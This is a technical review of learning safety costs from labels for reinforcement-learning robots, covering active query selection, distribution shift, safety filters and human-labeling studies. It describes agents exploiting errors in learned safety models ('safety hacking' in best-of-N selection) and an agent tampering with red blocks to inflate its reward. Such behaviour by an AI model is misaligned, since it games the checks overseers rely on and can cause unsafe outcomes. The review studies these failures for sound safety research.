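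On the other ten tasks, random choice was often as good as CV selection, and it had the lower cost on five. CV selection earned more reward on ten of the 12 tasks, but usually by less than the variation between runs. The design of the estimator mattered more than the choice of runs to label, since TraCeS with randomly chosen runs met the limit on ten tasks and the cost-threshold baseline with 1,000 labels met it on two.

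With CV selection, the smaller budget mostly reduced reward rather than safety. Going from 5,735 labeled runs to 1,000 on Walker2d cut the reward by a quarter, while going from 8,832 to 1,000 on CarRun cut it by less than 1%. Low and colleagues also limited TraCeS to 3,000 labels on two Point Circle tasks, slightly fewer than RLSF used. TraCeS's rewards were within about 3% of RLSF's, but its true costs were 15.5 and 22.2, compared with 1.6 and 2.6 for RLSF. RLSF had the advantage of being given the limit. These tests changed both the cost model and the selection rule, so they don't show whether selecting runs by novelty or by CV works better.

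### Asking only what could change the choice

Some uncertainty isn't worth resolving. Suppose engineers have four controllers for the laundry robot and know how fast each one is, but are still learning each controller's cost minus the limit. A controller is acceptable if this difference is zero or less.

| Controller | Trips per hour | Plausible cost relative to the limit | What the engineers know |
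|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −4 to −2 | Acceptable |
| B | 5 | −3 to 5 | Unclear, but slower than A |
| C | 8 | −1 to 2 | Unclear, and faster than A |
| D | 10 | 1 to 4 | Unacceptable |

Only C's cost could change the engineers' decision. They would choose A over B whatever label B received. A rule based on uncertainty alone would still select B for labeling, because B has the widest range of possible costs.

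Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL). It assumes a fixed list of options, a known reward for each, and an unknown cost that is a weighted sum of known features. ACOL repeats three steps:

1. It calculates a confidence range for each option's cost from the latest round of answers. It discards the answers from earlier rounds, because its guarantee requires this.
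2. It sets aside options that are certainly acceptable, certainly unacceptable, or worse than the best option already known to be acceptable.
3. It chooses queries that shrink the widest range among the options that remain. These queries may concern an option it has set aside, if that option shares features with one still in doubt.

When no options remain in doubt, ACOL returns the best acceptable one. It may try unacceptable options before then, which is harmless in a simulator.

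Lindner and colleagues also prove how many queries any algorithm needs. With random noise of variance 1 in the answers and a permitted error probability δ, the average number N satisfies

$$\mathbb E[N] \ge 2\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\max_x \frac{w(x)^2}{m(x)^2}$$

The maximum covers only options with at least as much reward as the best acceptable one. The margin m(x) is the distance between an option's cost and the limit, and w(x) measures how little the chosen mix of queries reveals about that option. For a single option with w = 1, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 424 queries, and halving the margin quadruples it. The number of queries ACOL needs is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in the worst case.

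In one set of tests, only two options were relevant to the decision, and the researchers added more and more irrelevant ones. The median number of queries over 30 seeds grew for random choice and for a rule that reduced uncertainty everywhere, but not for ACOL. All the methods eventually found the right answer.

A simulated driving test used yes/no answers about precomputed controllers. ACOL needed the fewest queries of the methods with guarantees, but that was still about 100,000. A simpler greedy version, which keeps all its answers and uses narrower confidence ranges, needed about 1,000. It kept finding the right controller in the tests, but has no guarantee of doing so. The researchers could check its choices only because they knew the true constraint.

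Most of the benefit may come from discarding irrelevant options rather than choosing carefully among the rest. When the ranges were narrowed, querying at random among the options still in doubt sometimes did quite well. In one group of synthetic problems, asking about the doubtful option with the highest reward beat the greedy version of ACOL, but this didn't hold in the other tests.

A robot that is still learning has no fixed list of policies, so ACOL doesn't apply directly. RLSF and TraCeS still get part of its benefit because they request labels only for behavior that the current policy produces, but they don't check whether a label could change what the policy does next.

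### Active queries for other kinds of feedback

Recent studies also use active query selection, but seldom to learn a cost from safety labels. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) ask several simulated labelers whether an action was right or wrong. After each run, their method selects the steps where it is least clear whether the chosen action was best, and gives more weight to labelers who prove reliable. In preliminary tests, agents learned faster on most tasks and outperformed the baselines at controlling blood glucose in a diabetes simulator.

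*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) asks an expert for new demonstrations instead of labels. This avoids the need for examples of unsafe behavior, but requires someone who can do the task well.

*General Hazard Detection* (2026) is closer to safety labeling. It trains classifiers to recognize whether scenes comply with safety rules. On construction and warehouse scenes, active selection cut the number of human annotations needed for high performance by 65–73%. Those savings may not carry over to a learning agent, because its behavior changes while people are labeling it.

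### What the selection rules can miss

New states may be harmless. If the laundry robot moves to a house with a different floor plan, almost every state is new, so the novelty rule sends nearly every trip to the labeler. This wastes labels on safe trips but doesn't keep unsafe ones from being labeled.

A confident but mistaken model is a more serious problem. Suppose every labeled trip took place on a dry floor, and the model gives a wet patch a 99% chance of being safe. Entropy sampling ranks the patch near the bottom. Disagreement sampling also misses it if all the networks were trained on the same dry trips and generalize in the same way. Novelty sampling can find the patch if the robot's sensors register it.

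If the robot's sensors don't detect that a floor is wet, it looks the same as a dry one, and no rule based on the robot's state can tell them apart. SimHash can also give the same code to states that the sensors do distinguish. Doubling every number in a state doesn't change the signs that make up its code, so a robot at speed 2 with load 4 has the same code as one at speed 1 with load 2, however many rows the matrix has. The faster, heavier robot may be much harder to stop. Such exact scaling is rare with dozens of sensor readings, but coarse groups can still mix safe and unsafe states.

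Choosing trips at random doesn't depend on what the model or the sensors can detect. If a hidden hazard affects 1% of trips, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected trip. If it affects 0.1% of trips, the chance is 18%.

### Measuring the violation rate with a separate random sample

The share of unsafe trips among those chosen to train the cost model is a misleading estimate of how often the robot is unsafe. Suppose 500 of 10,000 trips contain unfamiliar states and 30% of those are unsafe, compared with 1% of the other 9,500. The table shows what a labeler would find on average in 200 trips chosen mostly for novelty and in 200 chosen at random.

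| Trips | Total | Actually unsafe | Chosen for novelty | Found unsafe | Chosen at random | Found unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 150 | 180 | 54 | 10 | 3 |
| Familiar | 9,500 | 95 | 20 | 0.2 | 190 | 1.9 |
| All | 10,000 | 245 (2.45%) | 200 | 54.2 (27%) | 200 | 4.9 (2.45%) |

The actively chosen labels overstate the violation rate elevenfold. If the unfamiliar trips had been mostly harmless, the labels could have understated it. The cost model can still learn from these labels because each one is correct for its own trip.

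Engineers can correct the proportion by weighting each group by its true size, but the correction is unreliable when one group has few labels. A sample of 20 familiar trips has an 82% chance of containing no unsafe ones, in which case the corrected estimate would be about 1.5%. If the rule never selects a familiar trip, weighting cannot correct the proportion. A separate random sample of 200 trips gives an estimate that is right on average, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

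*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a random sample to decide which recorded trajectories are safe enough for an agent to imitate. A model trained on safety comparisons scores every trajectory, and 200 randomly drawn trajectories are labeled as exceeding the cost limit or not. The procedure then looks for a cutoff score above which it can show that at most 25% of the trajectories are unsafe. For example, a cutoff that keeps the top 15% has about 30 of the 200 labeled trajectories above it, and it passes if no more than four of those are unsafe. The chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the trajectories are unsafe is at most 10%.

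The labels came from the benchmark's true cost. The procedure could certify a selection on only four of 15 tasks. On the other 11, it reported that it could not certify one and used a cautious, uncertified selection instead. Policies trained on the selections met the cost limit on 12 tasks, although the certificate covers the recorded trajectories rather than the policy's behavior.

Labels on randomly sampled behavior can also be useful for training. A classifier that Haroon and Fleming trained on the 200 labels alone led to safe policies on 11 tasks, one fewer than the full method. But the same labels can't be used both to train and to certify, because the certificate is valid only if the scores are fixed before anyone draws the random sample.

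## Tests of the learned cost in states the agent newly reaches

Labels cover the steps a robot has already taken, and further training changes where it goes. Suppose a cost model is right about 99% of the labeled steps, and all its mistakes are in the gap between a banister and a plant stand. The model predicts no cost there, even though the robot scrapes the banister when it squeezes through. Only 1% of the labeled steps were in the gap, but it is a shortcut, so training makes the robot use it more often. Once the robot spends 20% of its steps there, the same model is wrong 20% of the time.

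The difference between the labeled states and the states the agent now visits is called distribution shift. The shift is systematic here because PPO-Lagrangian optimizes for high reward and low predicted cost, which steers the agent away from states where the model overestimates the cost and toward states where the model underestimates it.

### How far a small error can grow

Let $\rho_{\text{lab}}(s,a)$ be the share of labeled steps with state s and action a, and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ the share under the new policy. Let e(s, a) be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. If the new policy visits no state and action more than k times as often as the labeled data did, then

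$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a) \;\le\; k \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\text{lab}}(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

So the new error is at most k times the labeled error. With a labeled error of 1% and k = 20, the new error can reach 20%, as it does in the gap. On a 1,000-step run, the model could then miss 200 costly steps, when the limits on Goal were only 20 and 40.

A state with no labels has no bound, because no finite k satisfies the condition. The model may still be right about that state, but its accuracy on labeled data is not evidence that it is. This is why RLSF's novelty rule selects such states for labeling.

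Small policy changes also compound. If no state's share of visits grows by more than 10% per update, k is at most 2.6 after ten updates but can exceed 100 by the 49th. The bound for a 1% error is then above 100%, so it no longer limits the error.

### Selection for the model's mistakes

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a simple way of optimizing against a learned safety model. A system draws N candidates, which can be text responses or whole trajectories from a fixed policy, discards those that the safety model rejects, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest learned reward. "Safety hacking" occurs when that candidate passes the safety model but is unsafe.

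Drawing N candidates can make any one outcome at most N times as likely, so N plays the role of k. In the worst case, a share ε of candidates is unsafe, passes the filter and scores higher than every safe candidate. The system then returns an unsafe candidate whenever it draws one:

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With ε at 1% and N at 20, this is 18%, close to the simple bound of 20%. With 500 candidates, it is 99%.

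The outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring candidates tend to be safe or unsafe. In a simulated example, 39% of candidates were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model made much larger random errors on the unsafe candidates, so a few of them got very high scores. When the highest-scoring accepted candidate was returned, 2.3% of outputs were unsafe with one candidate and 99.96% were unsafe with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates kept the unsafe share near the one-candidate level.

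The effect was smaller with real language-model responses. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from safety benchmarks, filtered them with one safety classifier and used another to judge the results. The unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one response to 13.4% with 256. When they swapped in a different reward model and kept the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%. So stronger selection made the filter's mistakes more harmful only when the reward model favored them. (The second classifier also makes mistakes, so these rates are approximate.)

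A robot that needs a safety constraint is likely to be in the worse position, because unsafe behavior often earns more reward, as it does on the quick route along the top step. However, the theorems assume that candidates are drawn independently from a fixed source, so they don't cover reinforcement learning, where each update changes the source. Wachi and colleagues suggest that adaptive methods may exploit errors more strongly, but they didn't test this.

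### Familiar hazards in new situations

A state can be new because it combines known hazards in a new way or because it contains a new kind of hazard. If people have labeled trajectories across wet floors and past stairs but none that included glass, a wet top step is a new combination and a glass door is a new kind of hazard. Most tests concern familiar hazards.

Chirra and colleagues trained RLSF with the simple Point robot, froze the learned cost, and used it to train a four-legged robot called Doggo from scratch. They averaged the results over three training runs.

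| Task | Measure | Doggo with the true cost | Doggo with Point's learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps that broke the rule | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (limit 40) | Reward | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal (limit 40) | True cost | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo was at least as safe with the transferred cost, but it earned 26% less reward on Circle and 17% less on Goal. This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that costs are reusable, although the test changed the robot but not the task.

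The transfer was easier because the cost model received sensor readings about goals, boundaries and obstacles, but not the robot's own velocity or acceleration, and because both robots faced the same hazards. A cost model without the robot's speed as an input would be less useful on the landing, where a fast approach to the stairs is more dangerous than a slow one.

Labels can also contain information about the robot's body. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) found that constraints inferred from expert demonstrations mark the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. These states depend on how the robot moves. A heavy robot a meter from the stairs may be unable to stop in time, while a light one still can. People who press a stop button early might include the heavy robot's braking distance in their labels, and the learned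 cost would then be wrong for the light one. Chirra and colleagues' script avoided this problem by labeling only actual violations.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* kept the robot and the hazards the same, so only the policy changed. One version of its method, PbCRL, used only labels collected before policy training, while the full version also used labels collected during training.

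| Task | Limit | Earlier labels only: reward; true cost | With new labels: reward; true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 24.79; 22.7 | 23.41; 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 3.77; 37.5 | 3.20; 34.9 |

With the new labels, both averages fell under the limit. Over five training runs, the difference in cost is about four standard errors on Goal but one on Push, where the evidence is therefore weak. The shift in states was probably mild, because most of the earlier labels described an agent trained on the true cost. Labels from a reckless early policy might have left a larger gap. The full version also readjusted the dead zone as the policy changed, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retraining on the new labels.

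*SAFE* (2025) tests a failure detector on entirely new tasks, using robots whose policies take camera images and a written instruction as input. People or software label each run a success or a failure, and a small network learns to predict the label from the policy's internal features. One version pushes up the score of every step in a failed run, much as RLSF copies a label to every step it covers. The labels mark task failures, such as a missed grasp, so they are only a stand-in for harm.

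The table shows how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, averaged over four simulated combinations of policy and benchmark. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, scoring each step separately | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Similarity to the nearest labeled examples | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance from the labeled examples | 80.3% | 67.5% |

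Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. The four detectors were almost equally good on the training tasks, so testing only on those tasks would not have revealed the ten-point gap between the best and the worst on new tasks. The failures on new tasks were of familiar kinds, such as dropped objects and missed grasps, which probably made them easier to detect.

SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a cutoff with a known error rate. That error rate is guaranteed only if new runs come from the same source as those examples, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the technique to runs that people judged unsafe and stopped, and uses the resulting alarm to trigger a backup mode. If the backup mode takes the robot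 to new states, the error rate measured earlier may no longer apply.

The policy needs testing in new states as well as the cost model, because even a correct cost wouldn't make a policy safe everywhere. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to manage simulated diabetes. Policies that met the safety constraints in training often broke them on new patients. Filtering out unsafe actions with a learned model of the patient increased the time spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% for strong methods, including PPO-Lagrangian.

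### Hazards missing from the training data

A camera-based safety system can miss a new hazard even if its classifier works. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling a bag of candy. The filter uses a failure classifier trained on manually labeled images and a world model, a separate network that predicts what will follow from an action. It overrides the action if the predicted outcome leads to a failure.

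In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how a world model's wrong predictions can hide danger from a safety classifier. Their simulated car had to avoid two areas, and the training data never showed it entering one of them. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the car in the predicted images jumped back to a safe place. The classifier could judge those images correctly and still miss the danger.

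UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. In one test, the training data contained 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden region. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar caught 56% of the unsafe states, because the world model tends to predict familiar scenes even when those predictions are wrong.

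Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement using held-out drives. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognized from 95% to 43%.

They also tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The training data included toppled stacks but didn't cover every way of toppling one.

| Filter | Block removed safely | Stack toppled | Ran out of time |
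|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, also counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but it overrode the robot's actions 38% of the time instead of 7%. One attempt in five still ended in a toppled stack. With the more cautious method in the last row, the robot toppled slightly fewer stacks but often failed to finish. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, and an alarm for unfamiliar ones won't catch those errors.

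The opposite mistake is to treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous. *SAFE* argues against this for robots that handle many tasks, because they often meet new but harmless scenes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) still uses distance from the training data, which requires no examples of failure, but it also checks whether the robot's successive plans contradict each other.

### New labels or limited change

Labeling a random sample of the current policy's behavior addresses distribution shift by returning k to about 1, where it stays until the next update. Labelers can also identify a new kind of hazard if they can see it. But the robot has to reach the dangerous state first, unless someone labels the state without the robot visiting it, as in SABRE.

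The alternative is to limit how far the policy moves from the labeled data. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound for this that depends on an average ratio instead of the largest one. Let κ be the unsafe share among candidates that pass the safety model, before any selection by reward. Let C be the average, over the outputs the system now returns, of how many times more likely each one has become. Then

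$$\big|P(\text{safety hacking}) - \kappa\big| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

If κ is 1% and C is 2, the unsafe share can't exceed 11%, however many candidates the system draws. The method keeps C small by subtracting a penalty with weight β from the reward. If the rewards span a range R, C is at most 1 + R/β.

Such a limit stops errors from growing but doesn't remove existing ones, and it can also block improvements. With the second reward model, which favored safe responses, the limited method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for unrestricted selection. Staying near the labeled trips would keep the laundry robot out of the gap by the plant stand, but it would also keep the robot from taking a new route that is faster and safer.

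### A cost written from a description

Neither approach works well when the recordings contain no accidents and the robot can't practice. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with a description of the danger in words. Their method, PROCO, has four stages:

1. A language model reads what each number in the robot's state means, along with the safety rule. It writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
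2. Software checks the function on 100 unsafe examples, all of which it must flag. It must also flag a share of the safe recordings that falls within a preset range. If it fails either check, the language model gets the results and tries again.
3. A model of the robot's movements, trained on the recordings, predicts short runs that start from recorded states. PROCO keeps the runs that the new function marks as unsafe.
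4. An existing offline algorithm learns from these runs which recorded states lead to an unavoidable violation, and trains a policy to avoid them.

The stricter rule helps because predictions get worse with every step. If the written cost begins half a meter before the stairs, a predicted run reaches the penalized area in fewer steps, so less error has built up by then.

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the training recordings for 17 simulated tasks, then tested three offline algorithms with and without PROCO. Costs are divided by the limit, so a policy is safe if its cost is 1 or below.

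| Algorithm | Safe tasks: alone; with PROCO | Average cost: alone; with PROCO | Average reward: alone; with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0; 15 | 10.70; 0.60 | 0.50; 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1; 12 | 4.96; 0.69 | 0.38; 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2; 8 | 6.99; 1.44 | 0.38; 0.19 |

FISOR failed on all 17 tasks when its training data contained no unsafe examples. PROCO made it safe on 15 of them, but its average reward fell by 72%. Some of the lost reward had come from unsafe behavior, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the caution was unnecessary. When the full set of unsafe recordings was available, PROCO still reduced violations but also lowered reward somewhat, so whether to use it depended on whether safety or reward mattered more.

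Safety depended on the checks on the language model's work. It was poor without the second stage, and also when the cost function was no stricter than the rule. Results were less safe with DeepSeek R1 as the language model than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

PROCO needs a rule that someone can put into words. The 17 tasks involve obstacles and speed limits, which are easy to describe, and the robot's state is a list of numbers with known meanings. For the staircase, a rule such as "stay well back from the edge" could provide a cautious first cost, and labels could then show where it is too strict.

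*AnySafe* (2025) builds on the same kind of camera-based filter as UNISafe, but lets the user change what counts as a failure while the robot is running by supplying a picture of a new hazard. A photograph of a glass door might be enough to add the door to the things the robot should avoid.

Specifying hazards with words or pictures helps only with hazards that someone has thought of. UNISafe's car test comes closest to testing a hazard that nobody specified, and it succeeded because the world model's predictions became uncertain near the forbidden region. A new hazard that looks like ordinary floor would not produce that uncertainty.

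## Studies in which people labeled agent behavior

Most experiments on learned costs use labels generated by a script. In their slides on RLSF, Chirra and colleagues list tests with human subjects as future work and expect real feedback to be noisier than the feedback they used. A few groups have trained agents on people's safety judgments. The most extensive of these studies also tried to avoid accidents during training by having people judge accidents that happened only in computer-generated video.

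### Labeling trips that never happened

Rules such as novelty sampling choose from trips the robot has already made. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a method called ReQueST that makes up new trips instead. It has three stages:

1. Software trains a model of the environment on recordings of an agent moving around in it. For the laundry robot, this model would predict what the camera sees after each movement.
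2. The software uses the model to generate short trajectories, and a person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several networks learn to predict the marks.
3. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts work. It plans by trying out actions in the environment model and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

To generate a trajectory τ, ReQueST solves

$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

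where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model. A large λ keeps the result realistic. J measures how useful a label would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it:

- **Disagreement** between the networks, to find steps they can't yet classify.
- **High predicted reward**, to reveal behavior that the model wrongly rates as good.
- **Low predicted reward**, to add examples of danger.
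- **Novelty**, to cover states unlike those already labeled.

For the laundry robot, the third version might produce a video of the robot driving off the top step. Someone would label the video unsafe, and the real robot would stay upstairs.

ReQueST gives each label a fixed reward instead of turning the unsafe labels into a separate cost. In one test, the reward was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a step with a 50% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe would score 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Ray and colleagues criticize this fixed-penalty design, though the same labels could train a cost model.

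The first tests used simulated users. In one, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the final test. Agents that got labels only for places they had visited never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

That test was easier than it sounds because Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of the map by hand and set λ to zero, so a query could concern any point on the map, including the trap. They describe the setup as a sanity check. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

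ReQueST also beat the baselines in a car-racing game, where it had to learn the environment model from images. Leaving out the low-reward queries hurt performance most there, because the car seldom reached unsafe states otherwise. But Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that recording data for an environment model can itself involve unsafe behavior. They suggest recording a careful expert, or reusing one model for many tasks so that the harm happens only once.

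### Contractors in a 3D arena

DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), a summary for general readers, suggested 3D environments with more realistic physics as one of the next steps. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST in such an environment, with people supplying both the recordings and the labels. Their simulated agent sees a small image from its own viewpoint and has to collect three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

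Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arena and were told to explore as widely as possible without falling. The environment model was trained on their 15,000 recordings, each up to 15 seconds long.

One contractor then watched generated clips of up to 50 frames and drew a curve for each with the mouse. The height of the curve showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. It rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale whenever the agent got too close to the edge. The instructions gave no distance for "too close", so the contractor had to judge it from a blurry image. The contractor spent eight hours drawing 500 curves for random behavior, then two hours drawing 200 for clips with high or low predicted reward.

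| Agent | Apples eaten, out of three | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 on average | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than with trial and error |
| Trial and error with the true reward | 3 | More than 900 in training, even in the best case |
| Random movement | 1 on average | In about half of the test runs |

The trial-and-error agent lost one point for each fall. Rahtz and colleagues also tried penalties of 5 and 10 points, but the agent failed to learn the task with either. This supports Ray and colleagues' warning about penalties that are too large.

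All of ReQueST's falls in training happened while contractors were steering. There were probably dozens of them even in the best case (one-twentieth of 900 is 45). On a real landing, each fall would mean that a person had driven the robot down the stairs by remote control. Rahtz and colleagues did little to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that rewarding contractors for being careful could nearly eliminate them.

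To check whether the training data needed to include falls, the researchers removed every recording that contained one, retrained the environment model and collected new curves. The finished agent was about as safe as before, probably because the labels penalized the strip beside the edge, so the agent turned back before reaching a drop that was missing from the model's training data.

Some hazards have no intermediate zone between safe and unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where everything is fine until the robot lets go. They suggest that recordings of dropped plastic cups might help.

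In another version of the arena, the unsafe act was touching two red blocks. The distance between the blocks set the agent's reward, so an agent that pushed them apart could get a high reward without collecting apples. The trial-and-error agent did this and barely learned the task. Only ReQueST could do the task, although it touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version. The contractors could easily see this kind of tampering, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognize.

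### Where the 3D study fell short

Rahtz and colleagues also tried good/unsafe/neutral marks instead of curves, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an agent eating an apple, so the model had very few examples of success. The problem was with learning the task rather than the hazard. A cost model needs only the safety part of the labels, so simple marks might work better for it, but Rahtz and colleagues didn't test one. They say a comparison with a learned constraint would be invaluable.

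More labels would probably not have helped much, because performance leveled off after about 250 curves. The environment model was a larger problem. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colors, which made the clips harder to judge and the agent's plans less reliable.

The poor image quality also meant that Rahtz and colleagues couldn't test the finished agent properly inside the dynamics model. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. The count of training falls includes only the contractors' mistakes, not any falls in those trial runs. ReQueST greatly reduced the number of accidents needed to learn about a hazard, but the study doesn't show that engineers could know the agent was safe before deploying it.

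### Judging whether a robot falls over

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with human labels of whether HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fell forward or backward within 150 steps. In each training run, the methods learned from 100 trajectories labeled by a human annotator. The researchers turned off the task reward, so the agent learned only to avoid violations.

The annotator then judged ten test runs from each of three training runs per method, without knowing which method had produced them. Low and colleagues report averages and standard deviations. With only ten test runs each, just one set of counts fits those figures:

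| Method | Test runs without a fall | Count in each training run, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 9, 6 and 5 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 6, 5 and 4 |
| Cost-threshold baseline | 33.3% | 7, 2 and 1 |

TraCeS leads RLSF by five test runs out of 30, and three of those five come from its best training run. Even if all the test runs were independent, two equally good methods would differ by at least five about a quarter of the time. Runs of the same policy probably resemble one another, which weakens the evidence further. Reliably detecting a difference between 67% and 50% would take about 130 independent test runs per method.

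A fall is also easy to define. A program could detect one from the angle of the robot's body, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of judgment that makes human labels necessary. Labeling drives like the one around the pothole would be a much harder test.

Turning off the reward also made the problem easier, because running dangerously fast earned HalfCheetah nothing. The study therefore shows that TraCeS can train on a person's answers, but not that it can balance those answers against a task reward.

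### Tuning a walking robot

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, collected judgments about a physical four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. A safety filter adjusted the robot's steering to keep it clear of the obstacles, and four numbers controlled how cautious the filter was. When the researchers set two of these numbers from worst-case theory, the simulated robot was safe but failed to get through.

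A user found better settings for a robot over repeated rounds. In each round the robot tried three combinations of settings, and the user said which performed better and whether each was safe. There were 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 trials, 30 of them on the real robot. There were 13,310 possible combinations.

Both kinds of answer trained one score r for each setting, where a higher score is better:

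$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{c_p}\Big), \qquad P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta - r}{c_o}\Big)$$

Here 1 ≻ 2 means that the user prefers setting 1. The threshold β, which was zero, serves the same purpose as the imaginary trajectory in the combined loss. Unlike that loss, this model has separate noise constants for the two kinds of answer, $c_p$ and $c_o$, so people can be more consistent in one kind than in the other. The researchers chose both constants in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how consistent the user was.

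After the first round, the software tried only settings whose estimated score was at least half a standard deviation above the threshold. This makes unsafe trials less frequent but does not rule them out. Cosner and colleagues accept the remaining risk because the filter gives some protection at every setting the software can try.

The robot learned to walk between the obstacles, and the final settings also worked with other obstacle layouts. The user decided when the result was good enough, and the hardware tests didn't compare the method with another way of tuning. The learned score applies to whole controller settings, so it can't rate the individual steps of a new policy as a cost model would. The 120 trials were enough to tune four numbers, but a neural-network policy has far more.

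### A warning system trained on stopped runs

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that is closer to a cost model because it learns which states are dangerous. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops any that look unsafe. Software stores the state at each stop and later warns whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a stored state.

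Conformal prediction sets r. With N stored states and a permitted miss rate of ε, the method ranks the distances between each stored state and its nearest neighbor, and r is roughly the distance with rank

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. With 25 stops and a miss rate of 10%, k is 24. If future runs come from the same source, the system then gives a warning in at least 90% of the runs that the person would have stopped, on average over repeated sets of labels.

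The formula also determines how many stops the method needs. Guaranteeing a 10% miss rate takes at least nine. With eight, k would be 9 but there would be only eight distances, so the only way to guarantee that rate would be to give a warning everywhere. A 1% miss rate takes 99 stops. If the robot does something unsafe in one run out of 100, someone would have to watch about 900 runs to collect nine stops and about 9,900 to collect 99.

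The guarantee does not cover false alarms, which depend on how well the distance measure separates safe states from unsafe ones. It also applies to the person's judgment rather than to actual accidents, so if the person stops the agent early, the warnings will come early too.

After training on labeled videos, the system could predict when a camera-guided quadcopter would fail to fly through a gate. In a separate experiment, the researchers used human labels to make another quadcopter controller more cautious, then tested it in 30 physical flights across six navigation tasks.

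### What the human labels add

Scripted labels can't show whether people can make the judgments a method needs. The 3D study gives the clearest evidence that they can, at least for a visible edge. A contractor judged from poor images whether the agent was too close to the edge, and the simulator independently counted how often the resulting agent fell. In the HalfCheetah study, both the training labels and the test results depended on human judgment. An annotator who overlooked a certain kind of stumble in training would probably overlook it in the test too, making the method look safer than it was.

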